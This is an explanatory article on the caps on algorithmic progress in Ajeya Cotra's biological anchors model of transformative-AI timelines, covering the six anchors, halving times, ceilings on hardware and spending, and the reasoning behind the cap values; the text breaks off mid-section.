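# Caps on total algorithmic progress in the biological anchors model of AI timelines

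## The 2020 report and its six estimates of training cost

The biological anchors model is a method of forecasting when artificial intelligence could become powerful enough to transform the world economy. Ajeya Cotra, a senior research analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, set it out in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft of more than 200 pages. Cotra used the human brain, and the evolution that produced it, as rough guides to how much computation training such an AI would take, and then estimated when someone could afford that much. In the model, better algorithms reduce the computation needed over time, but only down to a limit. This limit (the cap) depends on which of six hypotheses about how much computation training requires is true.

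Transformative AI (TAI) is AI whose effect on the world is at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an episode of a podcast on AI risk, Cotra told Filan that in economic terms this would mean growth ten times faster, with the economy doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25.

Cotra asks in which year some AI project could afford the computation to train a single "transformative model", one that would have as much impact as the Industrial Revolution if people ran many copies of it. That year is a proxy for the arrival of transformative AI (TAI), which could come earlier if a collection of cheaper specialised models has the same impact first, or later if the computation is affordable but the right data and training environments don't exist yet. Open Philanthropy mostly wanted to know whether there was a serious chance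 of TAI within 10 to 20 years, because that would change how much it spent on AI risk and how specific its bets could be.

In the 1990s, Ray Kurzweil and others had already estimated the brain's computation and asked when a computer that powerful would become cheap, say $1,000 or $10,000. Their dates tended to fall between 2010 and 2030. Cotra told Filan she thought they had underestimated the cost of training. A computer powerful enough to run a human mind still needs the right program, and training is the search for that program. The search can take far more computation than running the program once it is found.

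### Required against affordable computation

The report measures training computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single arithmetic step. The notation 1e24 means a 1 followed by 24 zeros. An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten, so 3 OOM is a factor of 1,000.

For every year the model compares two quantities:

- training requirement = FLOP needed with 2020 algorithms × the fraction left after algorithmic progress
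- affordable computation = FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on the largest training run

Algorithmic progress here means only the savings from better algorithms. Cheaper or more plentiful hardware is counted in the estimate of how much computation a project could buy. Rohin Shah, who summarised the draft for the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of AI safety research, points out that the required computation is a probability distribution, while the affordable computation is a single number for each year. The forecast for a given year is therefore the share of the distribution that falls at or below that number.

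Affordable computation depends on two trends. The price of computation halves every 2.5 years and levels off after falling by about 6 OOM. Spending on the largest run reaches $1 billion in 2025 and then doubles every two years, up to a ceiling of 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy. Cotra based that ceiling on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program, which suggest that a government could spend around 0.75% of GDP for four years. She raised this to 1% for five years, then divided by five because she assumed that a whole project costs five times as much as its final training run. While both trends hold, affordable computation grows tenfold roughly every 3.7 years. Algorithmic progress also halves the training requirement every two to three years until it reaches the cap.

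The draft covers all of these trends fairly briefly. Most of it is about the remaining input, the 2020 requirement, which it estimates using the anchors.

### Four anchors that start from the brain's speed

An anchor is a hypothesis that uses some quantity in biology to estimate how much computation training a transformative model would take. Four of the six start from how fast the brain computes, which Joe Carlsmith, a colleague of Cotra's, had put at about 1e15 FLOP per second. The argument is that the brain has 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, each fires about once a second, and each firing is equivalent to one to ten FLOP. Neurons may also do a lot of complicated computing of their own, but there are about a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, so each neuron would have to do an extremely large amount of computation for neurons to account for most of the total. Cotra told Filan that the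 brain's computing speed was the most important parameter in the model, since it feeds into every anchor.

Cotra then assumed that a transformative model would need about ten times as much, 1e16 FLOP per subjective second. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person processes in one second. Engineered systems tend to be a couple of OOM less efficient than their natural counterparts, which raises the estimate, but a transformative model wouldn't have to do everything a brain does, which lowers it. The net increase of one OOM is a judgement, and she put wide error bars on it.

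The three neural network anchors take a model of this size and estimate the training cost from how existing networks behave:

training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × horizon length × number of data points

A network that runs on 1e16 FLOP per subjective second would have something like 3e14 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Cotra assumed that the number of data points needed grows as the parameter count to the power 0.8. For the median case, Shah gets about 1e13 data points, which gives 1e29 FLOP of training compute for each subjective second of horizon. Cotra's distributions centre about ten times higher, and Shah attributes this to her multiplying whole distributions, whereas he multiplied medians.

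The remaining quantity, horizon length, is how much experience, in subjective seconds, a model needs before anyone can tell whether a change improved it. In effect, it sets what counts as one data point. A language model predicts the next word and gets feedback immediately, while a model playing StarCraft may get feedback only after a ten-minute game. Someone working on a hard maths problem might take an hour before checking the answer. In natural selection, the feedback is whether an animal reproduces, which takes years.

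Cotra split the range into three bands of equal width on a logarithmic scale:

- **Short horizon:** 1 to 1,000 subjective seconds, with a median requirement of about 1e31 FLOP.
- **Medium horizon:** 1,000 to 1 million subjective seconds (17 minutes to 12 days), with a median of about 3e34 FLOP.
- **Long horizon:** 1 million to 1 billion subjective seconds (12 days to 32 years), with a median of about 1e38 FLOP.

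Horizon length, which moves the estimate by seven orders of magnitude, was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty. The case for long horizons is that a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, trained on the equivalent of 3,000 years of human reading and was still much less useful than a person for nearly every language-based job. Evolution presumably gave humans the ability to learn quickly by selecting over generations that lasted months or years, so reproducing it might take feedback on a similar timescale. The case for shorter horizons is that researchers have shortcuts. Human overseers can reward behaviour that they expect to pay off later, long tasks may break down into short reasoning steps, and skills learned on short problems sometimes carry over to long ones.

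The genome anchor keeps the brain-like running speed but cuts the parameter count to about 7.5e8, the number of bytes in the human genome. The reasoning is that evolution searched through compact genomes that code for big brains, and perhaps researchers could do the same. Each data point would last one to 32 subjective years. The median estimate is about 3e33 FLOP, well below that for the long-horizon network. Cotra doubted that anyone could quickly design such a model, because it would do millions of operations per parameter at each step, while ordinary networks do one to 100. She found the anchor a bit more plausible as a hint about how much of an ordinary network's training data needs to be long-horizon.

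### Two anchors that count computation directly

The lifetime anchor skips model size altogether. A person takes about 1e9 seconds, or 32 years, to grow from infancy to peak productivity. At 1e15 FLOP per second that makes

1e15 × 1e9 = 1e24 FLOP.

This is startlingly low. AlphaStar, the StarCraft program that DeepMind trained in 2019 for about $1 million, had already used around 1e23.

Cotra then moved the anchor up by about 3 OOM, to 1e27 FLOP, for several reasons. GPT-3 learned from about 100 human lifetimes' worth of experience and AlphaStar from about 10,000, yet neither is close to transformative. Babies are also born with a good deal built in, such as a feel for faces and for how objects behave, which a model might have to learn first. And if a lifetime of learning is more like manufacturing an artefact than running it, comparisons with other technologies suggest a penalty of 3 to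 5 OOM relative to nature. These reasons don't determine an exact figure, and she wrote that she had settled on 3 OOM "somewhat arbitrarily".

She made a second adjustment because no one had yet trained a transformative model. If 1e23 FLOP were enough, some rich company would presumably have trained one already, or at least a model with a massive economic impact. So she gave zero probability to any requirement below 1e23 FLOP and reduced the probability of values between 1e23 and 1e27, with smaller reductions towards the top of that range. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and raised its median to about 1e28 FLOP, 4 OOM above the raw count. The short-horizon network anchor lost about 10%, and the other anchors lost little.

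The highest estimate, the evolution anchor, is the total computation performed by all animal nervous systems over the course of evolution from the first neurons to humans. Neurons first appeared about 600 million years ago, or roughly 1e16 seconds. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor was something like a nematode worm, running at 1e4 FLOP per second, and that 1e21 of them were alive at any moment. That comes to 1e25 FLOP per second and about 1e41 FLOP in total.

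She left the evolution count unchanged, even though she thought engineers could fairly easily beat natural selection, for instance by using smaller populations or a less noisy measure of fitness. She did so partly because the count might be too low in other ways. Lowering it by several orders of magnitude would also have put it below the estimate for the long-horizon network, which makes little sense for a hypothesis in which our training methods are hardly better than blind evolution. She did adjust the other direct count, the lifetime figure, raising it ten-thousandfold.

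### The weights and the headline date

| Anchor | Median 2020 requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 1e28 | 5% |
| Short-horizon neural network | 1e31 | 20% |
| Genome | 3e33 | 10% |
| Medium-horizon neural network | 3e34 | 30% |
| Long-horizon neural network | 1e38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 1e41 | 10% |
| None of the six is enough | n/a | 10% |

Summaries of the draft disagree about some of these figures. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, gives the short horizon a weight of 15% and the long horizon 20%, the reverse of the table. It also gives medians of 1e32 for the short horizon, 1e37 for the long horizon and 1e33 for the genome. The table follows Cotra's own text, and the Alignment Newsletter has the same weights.

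At the 1e17 FLOP per dollar that Cotra used for 2020, a billion dollars would have bought 1e26 FLOP. That is a hundredth of the lifetime median and 15 OOM below the evolution median.

Each weight is the probability that the smallest training run that would work falls in that anchor's range. Cotra started with the largest amounts of computation. She thought it about 90% likely that the evolution anchor's computation or less would be enough, partly because AlphaStar learned to play a complicated game using less computation in its entire training run than our ancestors' nervous systems performed in one second. She put 80% on the long-horizon network's computation or less being enough. She gave the medium horizon the largest single share because she expected the shortcuts to shorten a naturally long task by 2 or 3 OOM, but perhaps not by 5 or 6. She gave the lifetime anchor only 5%, since models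 consistently need many more examples than people do to learn a comparable skill. For the 10% of cases in which no anchor is enough, she assumed that TAI doesn't arrive this century.

Combined with the price, spending and algorithm trends, this gives a median of about 2052 for the year a transformative model becomes affordable, with a 10% chance by 2031 and a little under 80% by 2100. Cotra thought the reasons to expect TAI earlier or later than that roughly cancelled out, and rounded to 2050 for TAI itself. She regarded anything from 2040 to 2080 as a plausible median. Hadshar notes in an analysis with the Forecasting Research Institute that Cotra moved her own median to 2040 in August 2022. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that the original date now looks decades too late.

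Most of the criticism Cotra received was about the weights. But she told Filan that the median hardly moved when she gave all six anchors equal weight or kept only the three neural network anchors. Equal weights did change the chance of TAI within five or ten years, where the lifetime anchor counts for much more.

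## The caps: their values, their shape and the reason for having them

In the biological anchors model, a halving time and a cap for each anchor determine how far better algorithms lower the training requirement. Cotra published a spreadsheet alongside the draft so that readers could enter their own values for both. The halving time applies from 2025 to 2100, and the spreadsheet describes the cap as the "maximum OOMs of improvement for this hypothesis by the end of the period". A cap of 4 orders of magnitude (OOM) means that the training requirement can fall to a ten-thousandth of its starting level by 2100, but no lower.

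The floor follows from the cap:

floor = 2020 training requirement ÷ 10^cap

The halving time measures the speed of progress, the cap is a total amount of improvement, and the floor is a number of FLOP. Two anchors can have the same halving time and different caps, or the same cap and very different floors. Cotra gives the values in the fourth part of the draft. The last column of the table, which is calculated from them, shows how long each anchor would take to reach its cap if its halving time never changed.

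| Anchor | Halving time (years) | Cap (OOM) | 2020 median (FLOP) | 2100 median (FLOP) | Years to use up the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 3.5 | 2 | 1e28 | 1e26 | 23 |
| Short-horizon neural network | 3 | 2 | 1e31 | 3e29 | 20 |
| Genome | 3 | 3 | 3e33 | 3e30 | 30 |
| Medium-horizon neural network | 2 | 3 | 3e34 | 3e31 | 20 |
| Long-horizon neural network | 2 | 4 | 1e38 | 1e34 | 27 |
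| Evolution | 2 | 5 | 1e41 | 1e36 | 33 |

The short-horizon row doesn't quite match the 2 OOM cap. A fall from 1e31 to 3e29 is only about 1.5 OOM, and a full 2 OOM would give a floor of 1e29. Rounding in both medians could just about explain the difference. A slowdown towards the end of the century can't explain it, because the lifetime anchor has the same cap and a slower halving time but still reaches the full 2 OOM by 2100. Cotra also states the cap in words as 2 OOM, so 1e29 is probably the better figure for the floor.

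Shah's 2020 summary has slightly different numbers, with caps of 1 to 5 OOM and halving times of two to three years. He warned that the figures were still changing. Some anchor presumably had a cap of 1 OOM at that point. It was most likely the lifetime anchor, since its later halving time of 3.5 years is also outside his range.

If we weight the caps by the probabilities that Cotra gave the anchors, the average is about 3 OOM, or a thousandfold saving.

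Each cap is a single number, although the requirement it applies to is a probability distribution that spans many orders of magnitude. Algorithmic progress shifts an anchor's whole distribution down without widening it. So a user who is unsure whether the long-horizon cap should be 3 or 6 OOM can't enter a range and has to rerun the spreadsheet with each value. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, thought that fixed values of this kind made the model overconfident. Astral Codex Ten quotes his objection that the halving time of computing prices and the efficiency of algorithms should have been distributions that change over time. Cotra has agreed that a proper version would put wide uncertainty on algorithmic progress.

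### How long the caps take to bind

A tenfold reduction takes 3.32 halvings, because 2 to the power 3.32 is 10. At a constant speed, then,

years to use up the cap = cap × 3.32 × halving time.

For the long-horizon network this is 4 × 3.32 × 2, or about 27 years. The six anchors all take between 20 and 33 years, a narrow range given that the largest cap allows a thousand times more improvement than the smallest. The anchors with smaller caps also have longer halving times, so they take almost as long to reach their caps. The genome anchor and the medium-horizon network have the same cap, but the genome anchor takes ten years longer to reach it.

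The spreadsheet counts algorithmic progress from 2025. According to Epoch AI, Cotra chose that year because she expected spending on the largest training runs to grow very fast until then and more slowly afterwards. With a constant halving time, progress would reach the first caps in about 2045 and the last, for the evolution anchor, in about 2058. For the remaining four decades until 2100, only the cap would affect the training requirement, whatever the halving time.

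In a reanalysis of the model, the speed of progress is again separate from the cap. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people, 80 of them forecasters with outstanding track records, predicted trends that bear on existential risk. Hadshar and the institute then put some of these predictions into Cotra's spreadsheet. They derived a halving time from a question about how efficiently researchers would be able to train image classifiers by 2024 and by 2030. The median forecast of the 80 gave a halving time of 1.6 years, which they applied to all six anchors. They left the caps at Cotra's values because the tournament had no question that corresponded to them. With a halving time of 1.6 years, the lifetime and short-horizon anchors would reach their caps in about 11 years instead of 20 or more, and the evolution anchor in 27 instead of 33, but the floors would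 stay the same. A shorter halving time only brings the same total progress forward, so anyone who thinks that Cotra underestimated the total has to change the caps.

### The curve

Shah describes Cotra's curves as "logistic curves in log space". Progress runs at a roughly constant rate at first, then slows, and levels off at the maximum. A logistic curve is the S-shaped curve that biologists use for a population filling its habitat. Here the number of OOM gained follows that curve, not the FLOP saved. On a logarithmic plot, the training requirement therefore levels off smoothly, whereas a constant halving time that suddenly stopped at the cap would give a sloping line with a corner.

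We can get a feel for the difference by taking the upper half of a logistic curve, the part where growth is already slowing, and starting it at the stated halving time. On this illustrative curve the speed at any moment is

speed = starting speed × (1 − share²),

where "share" is the fraction of the cap, counted in OOM, that algorithms have already used up. For the long-horizon network the halving time starts at 2 years. It has lengthened to 2.7 years when 2 of the 4 OOM are gone, and to more than 10 years when 3.6 are gone. After 27 years, when a constant speed would have used up the whole cap, the smooth curve has reached only about 3 OOM. That is a thousandfold saving, where the version with a corner already has ten-thousandfold. After 53 years it is at nearly 3.9.

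The straight line and the smooth curve start at the same speed and end at the same floor, so they differ only in between. The gap is widest when the straight line hits the cap, which happens in the 2040s and 2050s, around the model's median date. The gap is then about a quarter of the cap, or half an OOM for the lifetime anchor and 1.2 OOM for the evolution anchor. The years in the table are therefore the shortest times in which each anchor could reach its cap, and a smooth curve gets close to the floor only some decades later.

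### Why there has to be a ceiling

Without caps, the halving times would imply strangely low compute requirements by 2100. With a halving every two years, the requirements would halve about 37 times between 2025 and 2100, a fall of about 11 orders of magnitude. The medium-horizon requirement would drop from 3e34 FLOP to between 1e23 and 2e23 FLOP, so a transformative model could be trained with roughly the compute that AlphaStar took in 2019.

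The lifetime anchor has the longest halving time, but without a cap even its requirement would drop by 6.5 OOM, to about 3.5e21 FLOP. That is roughly a three-hundredth of the 1e24 FLOP that a person's brain performs by the age of 32. Such a low requirement could be right, since nobody has shown that brains are the most efficient learners possible, but a trend that researchers had observed for a few years in much narrower systems is weak evidence for it. Extended far enough, the trend becomes absurd, because after 93 halvings, or about 325 years, a single arithmetic step would be enough to train the model.

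So a steady halving can't continue forever, and a forecast that runs for 75 years needs some way of ending it. This argument doesn't establish where the limit is, since it would be just as sound with a cap of 1 OOM or 10 OOM.

It also doesn't require progress to stop. One reason Shah gives for expecting TAI earlier than the model's date is that several of the model's curves level off completely, when progress would more likely slow to a lower rate above zero. How much this matters depends on that rate. If the long-horizon network reaches its cap in 2052 and algorithms then improve by one halving every 20 years, the requirement in 2100 would be about five times lower than Cotra's floor, a small gain compared with the ten-thousandfold saving before 2052. With one halving every five years, it would be almost 800 times lower, and the real cap would be closer to 7 OOM than to 4.

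Besides steady improvement in architectures and learning methods, Cotra considered a breakthrough that would make training a transformative model broadly feasible where it had been impossible or astronomically expensive. The caps don't cover such a breakthrough. It fits most naturally in the spreadsheet's probability that none of the six anchors is enough, which the user sets for 2025 and 2100 and can let shrink in between. The caps limit only the progress within an anchor, assuming that anchor is the right one. The spreadsheet has no separate entry for a discovery that would make a world where the evolution anchor is right behave like one where the short-horizon network anchor is right, so a user would have to represent it by changing the anchors' weights.

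### The ceilings on price and spending

The model has two other ceilings, both on the side of what a project can afford.

The model caps the computation a dollar can buy at 1e24 FLOP. The 2025 value is 4e17, which leaves room for 6.4 OOM of improvement. If the price halved every 2.5 years, reaching the cap would take 53 years, until about 2078, so the hardware ceiling binds 20 to 30 years after the algorithmic caps do.

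Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute collected Cotra's remarks on where these hardware numbers come from. She considered two trends in deciding how fast prices would fall. Prices had fallen more slowly from 2008 to 2018 than before, probably because of diminishing returns in chip manufacturing. The older, faster trend had lasted much longer and had continued through more than one change in the type of hardware, and she didn't think it made sense to extend one slow decade over a period several times as long.

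For the ceiling, she listed already foreseeable improvements to silicon chips, including chips specialised for deep learning. Communication made up about 70 to 80% of the cost of a graphics processor, and specialised chips that reduced this cost could cut the total by about a factor of three. Using 8-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic could give another factor of two. Together these would give a one-time gain of about sixfold over five to ten years, less than 1 of the 6.4 OOM.

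Cotra wrote that she would bet on computation per dollar eventually passing this ceiling, perhaps by several orders of magnitude, through unforeseen improvements to silicon or a different technology such as optical computing. She considered the hardware forecast solid only until about 2040, and thought it was the estimate in the draft most likely to contain an error that an expert could already point out. She hadn't interviewed any hardware specialists or read the industry's own forecasts.

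The spending ceiling rises with the economy. Cotra set it at 1% of GDP, a figure she took from the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program, and assumed that GDP grows by 3% a year, so the ceiling is about nine times as high in 2100 as in 2025. Given an American GDP of about $21 trillion in 2020, her spending trend reaches the ceiling in the early 2040s, and spending then grows only as fast as the economy.

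| Ceiling | Value | When it binds | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 2 to 5 OOM, depending on the anchor | 2045 to 2058 at constant speed | Cotra's judgement for each anchor |
| Price of computation | 1e24 FLOP per dollar | About 2078 | A list of foreseeable improvements to silicon chips |
| Spending | 1% of the largest economy's GDP | Early 2040s | Two historical megaprojects |

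The algorithmic caps offer less to check than the ceilings on spending and hardware. A critic can dispute the spending ceiling's comparison with Apollo, and a chip engineer can go through the hardware list item by item. The algorithmic caps are also the only ceilings that vary with the anchor, because Cotra thought that a hypothesis on which training already takes little compute should leave less room to reduce it further. That reasoning concerns only the order of the caps, and it could support 1, 2 and 3 OOM as easily as 2, 4 and 5.

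### Where the halving times came from

There was more data on the speed of algorithmic progress, though not much. Cotra wrote that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends". She had spent less time thinking about this component than about any of the model's other three main components.

Her main source was *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), by Hernandez and Brown. They studied image classifiers, programs that sort photographs into categories. They rebuilt six of the best publicly available models from 2012 to 2019 and measured how many FLOP it took to train each one to match the 2012 performance of a network called AlexNet on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. EfficientNet B0, the 2019 model, needed about 44 times fewer FLOP than AlexNet. Across the six models, the FLOP needed halved roughly every 16 months.

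Hernandez and Brown also reported a longer series from outside machine learning. The time that the best commercial software took to solve a standard set of optimisation problems on fixed hardware halved about every 13 months between 1996 and 2017.

Cotra knew of one other systematic study, Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013). Cotra didn't examine it in detail, because most of it predates the deep learning boom and its results were hard to convert into FLOP needed for a fixed task. She relied on Paul Christiano, one of the project's technical advisers, who thought the six domains were consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months.

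Cotra then made all the halving times longer than 16 months, for three reasons:

- The studies covered narrow problems with clear benchmarks, which large groups of researchers could optimise directly.
- Nobody had trained a transformative model, so nobody could work on making that particular task cheaper. Savings would have to carry over from other tasks, such as classifying images or predicting text.
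- Halving the cost of a transformative model might take separate advances in several areas, such as vision, language and the control of movement.

Cotra's values of 2, 3 and 3.5 years are about 1.5, 2.3 and 2.6 times the 16 months for image classifiers. She gave no formula for the adjustment, and wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" in it and that some readers would think it more reasonable to adjust in the other direction. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute left the adjustment out of their main analysis because Cotra hadn't been explicit about her method and they didn't want to add a subjective step.

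Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that the readers who would have adjusted downwards were right. Later research found that the measured speed of progress can differ by an order of magnitude between tasks, and that it is slower on easy tasks, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements. Matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019, while building the most capable models is hard. On this account, the ImageNet figure was too slow even before Cotra slowed it further.

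These studies measured how fast algorithms improved, and none measured a limit, but they contain some evidence about how far algorithms can improve in total, and it fits poorly with the lower caps. Image classifiers improved by a factor of 44, or 1.6 OOM, in seven years, which is most of what the lifetime anchor allows for the whole century. For the optimisation software, halving every 13 months for 21 years comes to 19 halvings, or 5.8 OOM, which is more than Cotra allowed for any anchor, including evolution. Her reasons for expecting slower progress on a transformative model apply here too, since programmers can optimise directly for solving a standard set of problems. But these are reasons for a longer halving time, and algorithms that improve slowly can still improve a great deal in total.

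## Why a costlier hypothesis is given more room to improve

The reason on record for the unequal caps appears in a parenthesis in Shah's 2020 summary. He reports the assumption that more algorithmic progress is possible on problems of greater "technical difficulty". In the passage on algorithmic progress that Astral Codex Ten reprints, Cotra explains her halving times but gives no reason for the caps.

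Cotra uses "technical difficulty" to mean something closer to the training requirement than to a fact about the problem itself. Her definition depends on what researchers could design in roughly two to five years, starting from the methods of a given year. A model can therefore be technically difficult to train because the problem is hard or because current methods are bad at it. There is extra room for algorithmic improvement only in the second case.

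With the missing steps filled in, the argument might run like this:

1. Each cap applies only if its anchor is the right one.
2. If a high anchor is right, the methods of 2020 waste a great deal of computation.
3. Researchers can remove much of that waste by 2100.
4. If the lifetime anchor is right, the methods of 2020 already learn about as efficiently as a brain, so little waste remains.

If all of this holds, the caps should rise with the training requirement, and they do, from 2 orders of magnitude for the lifetime anchor to 5 for the evolution anchor.

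### What the anchors imply about the methods of 2020

Each anchor describes a different way the world might have been in 2020, and its cap is an estimate of how much algorithms could improve in that world. At most one anchor can be right, so the caps are consistent even though the same researchers would achieve a hundredfold saving under one anchor and a hundred-thousandfold saving under another. Cotra's weights likewise concern only the methods of 2020, not what researchers could achieve with the methods of 2050.

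Because the caps are tied to the anchors, the same compute requirement can have two different caps. Cotra gave the lifetime and evolution distributions a spread of about 5 OOM each, so they overlap, and a requirement of 1e35 FLOP is possible under either. Algorithmic progress could lower it to 1e33 under the lifetime cap, but to 1e30 under the evolution cap. This difference makes sense only if the room for progress depends on why the requirement is high, and not just on its size. Under the lifetime anchor, 1e35 FLOP means that a fairly efficient learner needed far more compute than expected, while under the evolution anchor it means that a crude search needed relatively little.

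Cotra's descriptions of these two anchors support this reading, because both are claims about efficiency. The lifetime hypothesis is that our architectures and training algorithms are about as efficient as human learning, while the evolution hypothesis compares them to natural selection. The evolution hypothesis even assumes that human designers have saved very little computation compared with simulating evolution from a primitive starting point, such as a randomly connected net of a few dozen neurons. If that were true, someone would probably find a better method within 80 years.

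The three neural network anchors fit the argument less well. They assume the same model size and number of data points, and differ only in horizon length, which has a median of 32 subjective seconds for the short horizon, about nine hours for the medium and about a year for the long. If the long-horizon anchor is right, training takes more computation because the task needs feedback after about a year and researchers in 2020 had no shortcut, not because their methods were clumsier in general. The extra computation counts as waste only if a shortcut exists.

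Some evidence suggests that shortcuts exist. A typical game of Dota, a team combat game, lasts about 20 minutes, but Cotra notes that OpenAI's program reached strong play with a horizon of only about two minutes. Its fast tactical play made up for mediocre strategy over the whole game. She also imagines a program that has to learn to control a complicated body and then keep walking left for 10,000 steps. Learning to walk takes many examples, each with feedback after a step or so. Learning to keep going left takes very few, so the average horizon stays short. In other tasks, the program may only have to act at the start, and then a simulation that takes comparatively little compute can play out the consequences.

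Cotra thought researchers were more likely to be able to reduce horizons to a few subjective minutes in 2030 or 2040 than in 2020. Going from a year to five minutes would save about 5 orders of magnitude, which is more than the long-horizon cap of 4. But she wrote that a more accurate model would represent this by making shorter horizons more probable over time, so she may not have counted the savings under the cap. If she didn't, it's unclear what the long-horizon anchor's extra room to improve consists of, since it differs from the short-horizon anchor only in horizon length.

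The genome anchor has about 400,000 times fewer parameters than the neural network anchors, but each data point lasts at least a subjective year. Its cap is 3 orders of magnitude, the same as for the medium-horizon network, which has far more parameters and a horizon of hours. Better methods would presumably save on different things in the two cases, so it would be a coincidence if the total savings were equal.

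### What better methods could save in evolution and in one lifetime

The argument is most convincing for the lowest and highest anchors. The evolution count multiplies a length of time, a number of animals and the computing speed of each, and natural selection didn't optimize any of these to save computation. Cotra points out that population sizes depend on how many animals an ecological niche can feed, and were probably far too large to be computationally efficient. Each tenfold cut in the population saves 1 OOM, so 1e18 animals instead of the count's 1e21 would save 3 OOMs, provided that selection still worked nearly as well with fewer variants.

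She also mentions the noise in natural fitness, where a slightly better animal may die by accident and a slightly worse one may have many young. The number of trials needed to detect a small advantage grows with the square of the noise, so a test with a tenth of the noise would need a hundredth of the trials, a saving of up to 2 OOM. Shorter feedback could save more, since selecting after a one-hour test of learning ability instead of a year of life would make each round almost 9,000 times shorter. These figures are illustrative, and the savings might not multiply neatly, but together they come to 9 OOM, well above the cap of 5.

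Gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, seems to offer another large reduction in compute. Natural selection tries random changes and keeps what survives, whereas gradient descent calculates, for every parameter at once, which direction of change would reduce the error. Getting the same information by changing one parameter at a time would take about as many trials as there are parameters, or hundreds of millions for a model with as many parameters as the genome has bytes.

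But researchers already had gradient descent in 2020. If the evolution anchor is right anyway, gradient descent must work badly on this problem, so it can't be part of the later progress. The same goes for any saving that researchers could have found and used within a few years of 2020. Smaller populations and cleaner tests are simple enough that Cotra could list them in a paragraph, so either they don't help much or the 2020 requirement should have been below 1e41 FLOP.

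Cotra deliberately didn't subtract these savings from the evolution anchor's requirement, which should therefore have been lower. The savings make up some of the room for progress she gives that anchor.

The 1e41 FLOP figure covers only nervous systems, and includes nothing for simulating bodies, plants or weather. Simulating the environment more efficiently would reduce the compute needed to run an artificial evolution, but it wouldn't reduce that figure. If a detailed world were necessary and took a lot of compute to simulate, the true requirement would be higher than the model's, and part of it would fall only as fast as simulation software improved.

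A single lifetime has much less computation to cut. The 32 years counted include sleep, and leaving it out cuts the total by about a third. Counting only eight hours a day for 20 years cuts it by a factor of five, still less than one order of magnitude. To use a hundred times less computation than a brain of the same speed, a model would have to learn in four months what takes a person 32 years.

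The lifetime anchor's median is 1e28 FLOP, compared with the brain's own 1e24, mostly because Cotra expected 2020 methods to be about a thousand times worse than a brain even if the lifetime hypothesis was right. A saving of 2 OOM brings the median down to 1e26, which is still a hundred times what a brain uses. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that little waste remains. That claim would be a good reason for a small cap if the anchor stood at 1e24. The brain is also a working example of a learner that needs 3 to 4 OOM less compute, which the other anchors lack.

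One reply is that the comparison makes the brain look more efficient than it is, because part of the gap comes from what babies have built in at birth. That part isn't waste, though nobody knows how large it is. Another reply is that engineers haven't closed the gaps Cotra cites between other human technologies and their natural counterparts, so perhaps AI researchers won't match the brain either. But if researchers can know about waste for decades and still be unable to remove it, that also weakens the case for the evolution anchor's larger cap.

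The contrast between evolution and childhood gives some support for a higher cap on the evolution anchor than on the lifetime anchor, but not for a lifetime cap as low as 2 OOM.

### Hard problems and wasteful methods

A high requirement doesn't by itself show that there is much room to improve, because the problem may simply be hard. Suppose one vehicle burns 5 litres of fuel per 100 kilometres and another burns 50. The second could be a badly tuned car, in which case a mechanic can save most of the fuel, but it could also be a loaded lorry on a mountain road, with nothing to save.

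For training, the distinction is

2020 training requirement = least FLOP that any method needs × waste factor of 2020 methods.

Algorithmic progress can reduce only the waste factor in a compute requirement. A requirement of 1e41 FLOP could be an unavoidable 1e40 multiplied by a waste factor of 10, or an unavoidable 1e30 multiplied by a waste factor of 1e11. The ideal cap would be 1 order of magnitude in the first case and 11 in the second, but the anchor estimates only the product of the two factors.

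Cotra describes two ways the requirement could exceed the long-horizon estimate. Gradient descent might get stuck in the many poor solutions that surround each good one, so that researchers couldn't find a transformative model even when the search space contained one. A better search method might fix this. Alternatively, a transformative model might have to be many orders of magnitude larger than she assumed, perhaps because the brain is much more powerful than we think, or it might need far more experience for each parameter. If the brain does a thousand times more useful computation than Carlsmith estimated, the requirement is much higher, but that doesn't make 2020 methods any more wasteful.

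From the lifetime anchor to the evolution anchor, the compute requirement rises by 13 OOM and the cap by 3. In effect, the model treats a little under a quarter of the increase in OOM as removable waste and the rest as difficulty, so the floors remain 10 OOM apart. The two caps would be equal if the increase were all difficulty, and the evolution cap would be 15 OOM if it were all waste.

Someone who doesn't know how the 13 OOM divides between waste and hard problems still has a reason to give the higher anchor more room. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that all of it is waste and a three-in-four chance that none of it is. The expected extra room is then about 3 OOM, close to the actual difference. So the objection doesn't change the order of the caps unless we're confident that high requirements come entirely from hard problems. It does make a single number for each cap misleading,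 because in this example the true difference is either 0 or 13 OOM.

Scott Alexander's point in Astral Codex Ten that algorithms improve faster on hard tasks does little to explain why anchors that require more compute get higher caps. Nobody had trained a transformative model by 2020, so the obvious improvements to that task were still to be made, whichever of the six anchors is right.

Researchers may not be able to remove waste even where it clearly exists. Cotra observes that gradient descent had been used for decades without a dramatic improvement in how many examples it needs. She thought it fairly unlikely that anyone would design by hand a learning algorithm that needed almost as few examples as people do. She expected researchers to use meta-learning instead, in which ordinary slow training produces a model that can then learn new skills quickly. The genome anchor raises the same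 problem, since nobody knows how to specify a model as compactly as a genome specifies a brain.

### Evidence from textbook algorithms

Computer scientists can state precisely how problems that need more computation leave more room for savings. Replacing a method that takes n² steps for a problem of size n with one that takes n × log₂ n steps cuts the number of steps by a factor of n ÷ log₂ n, which grows almost as fast as n.

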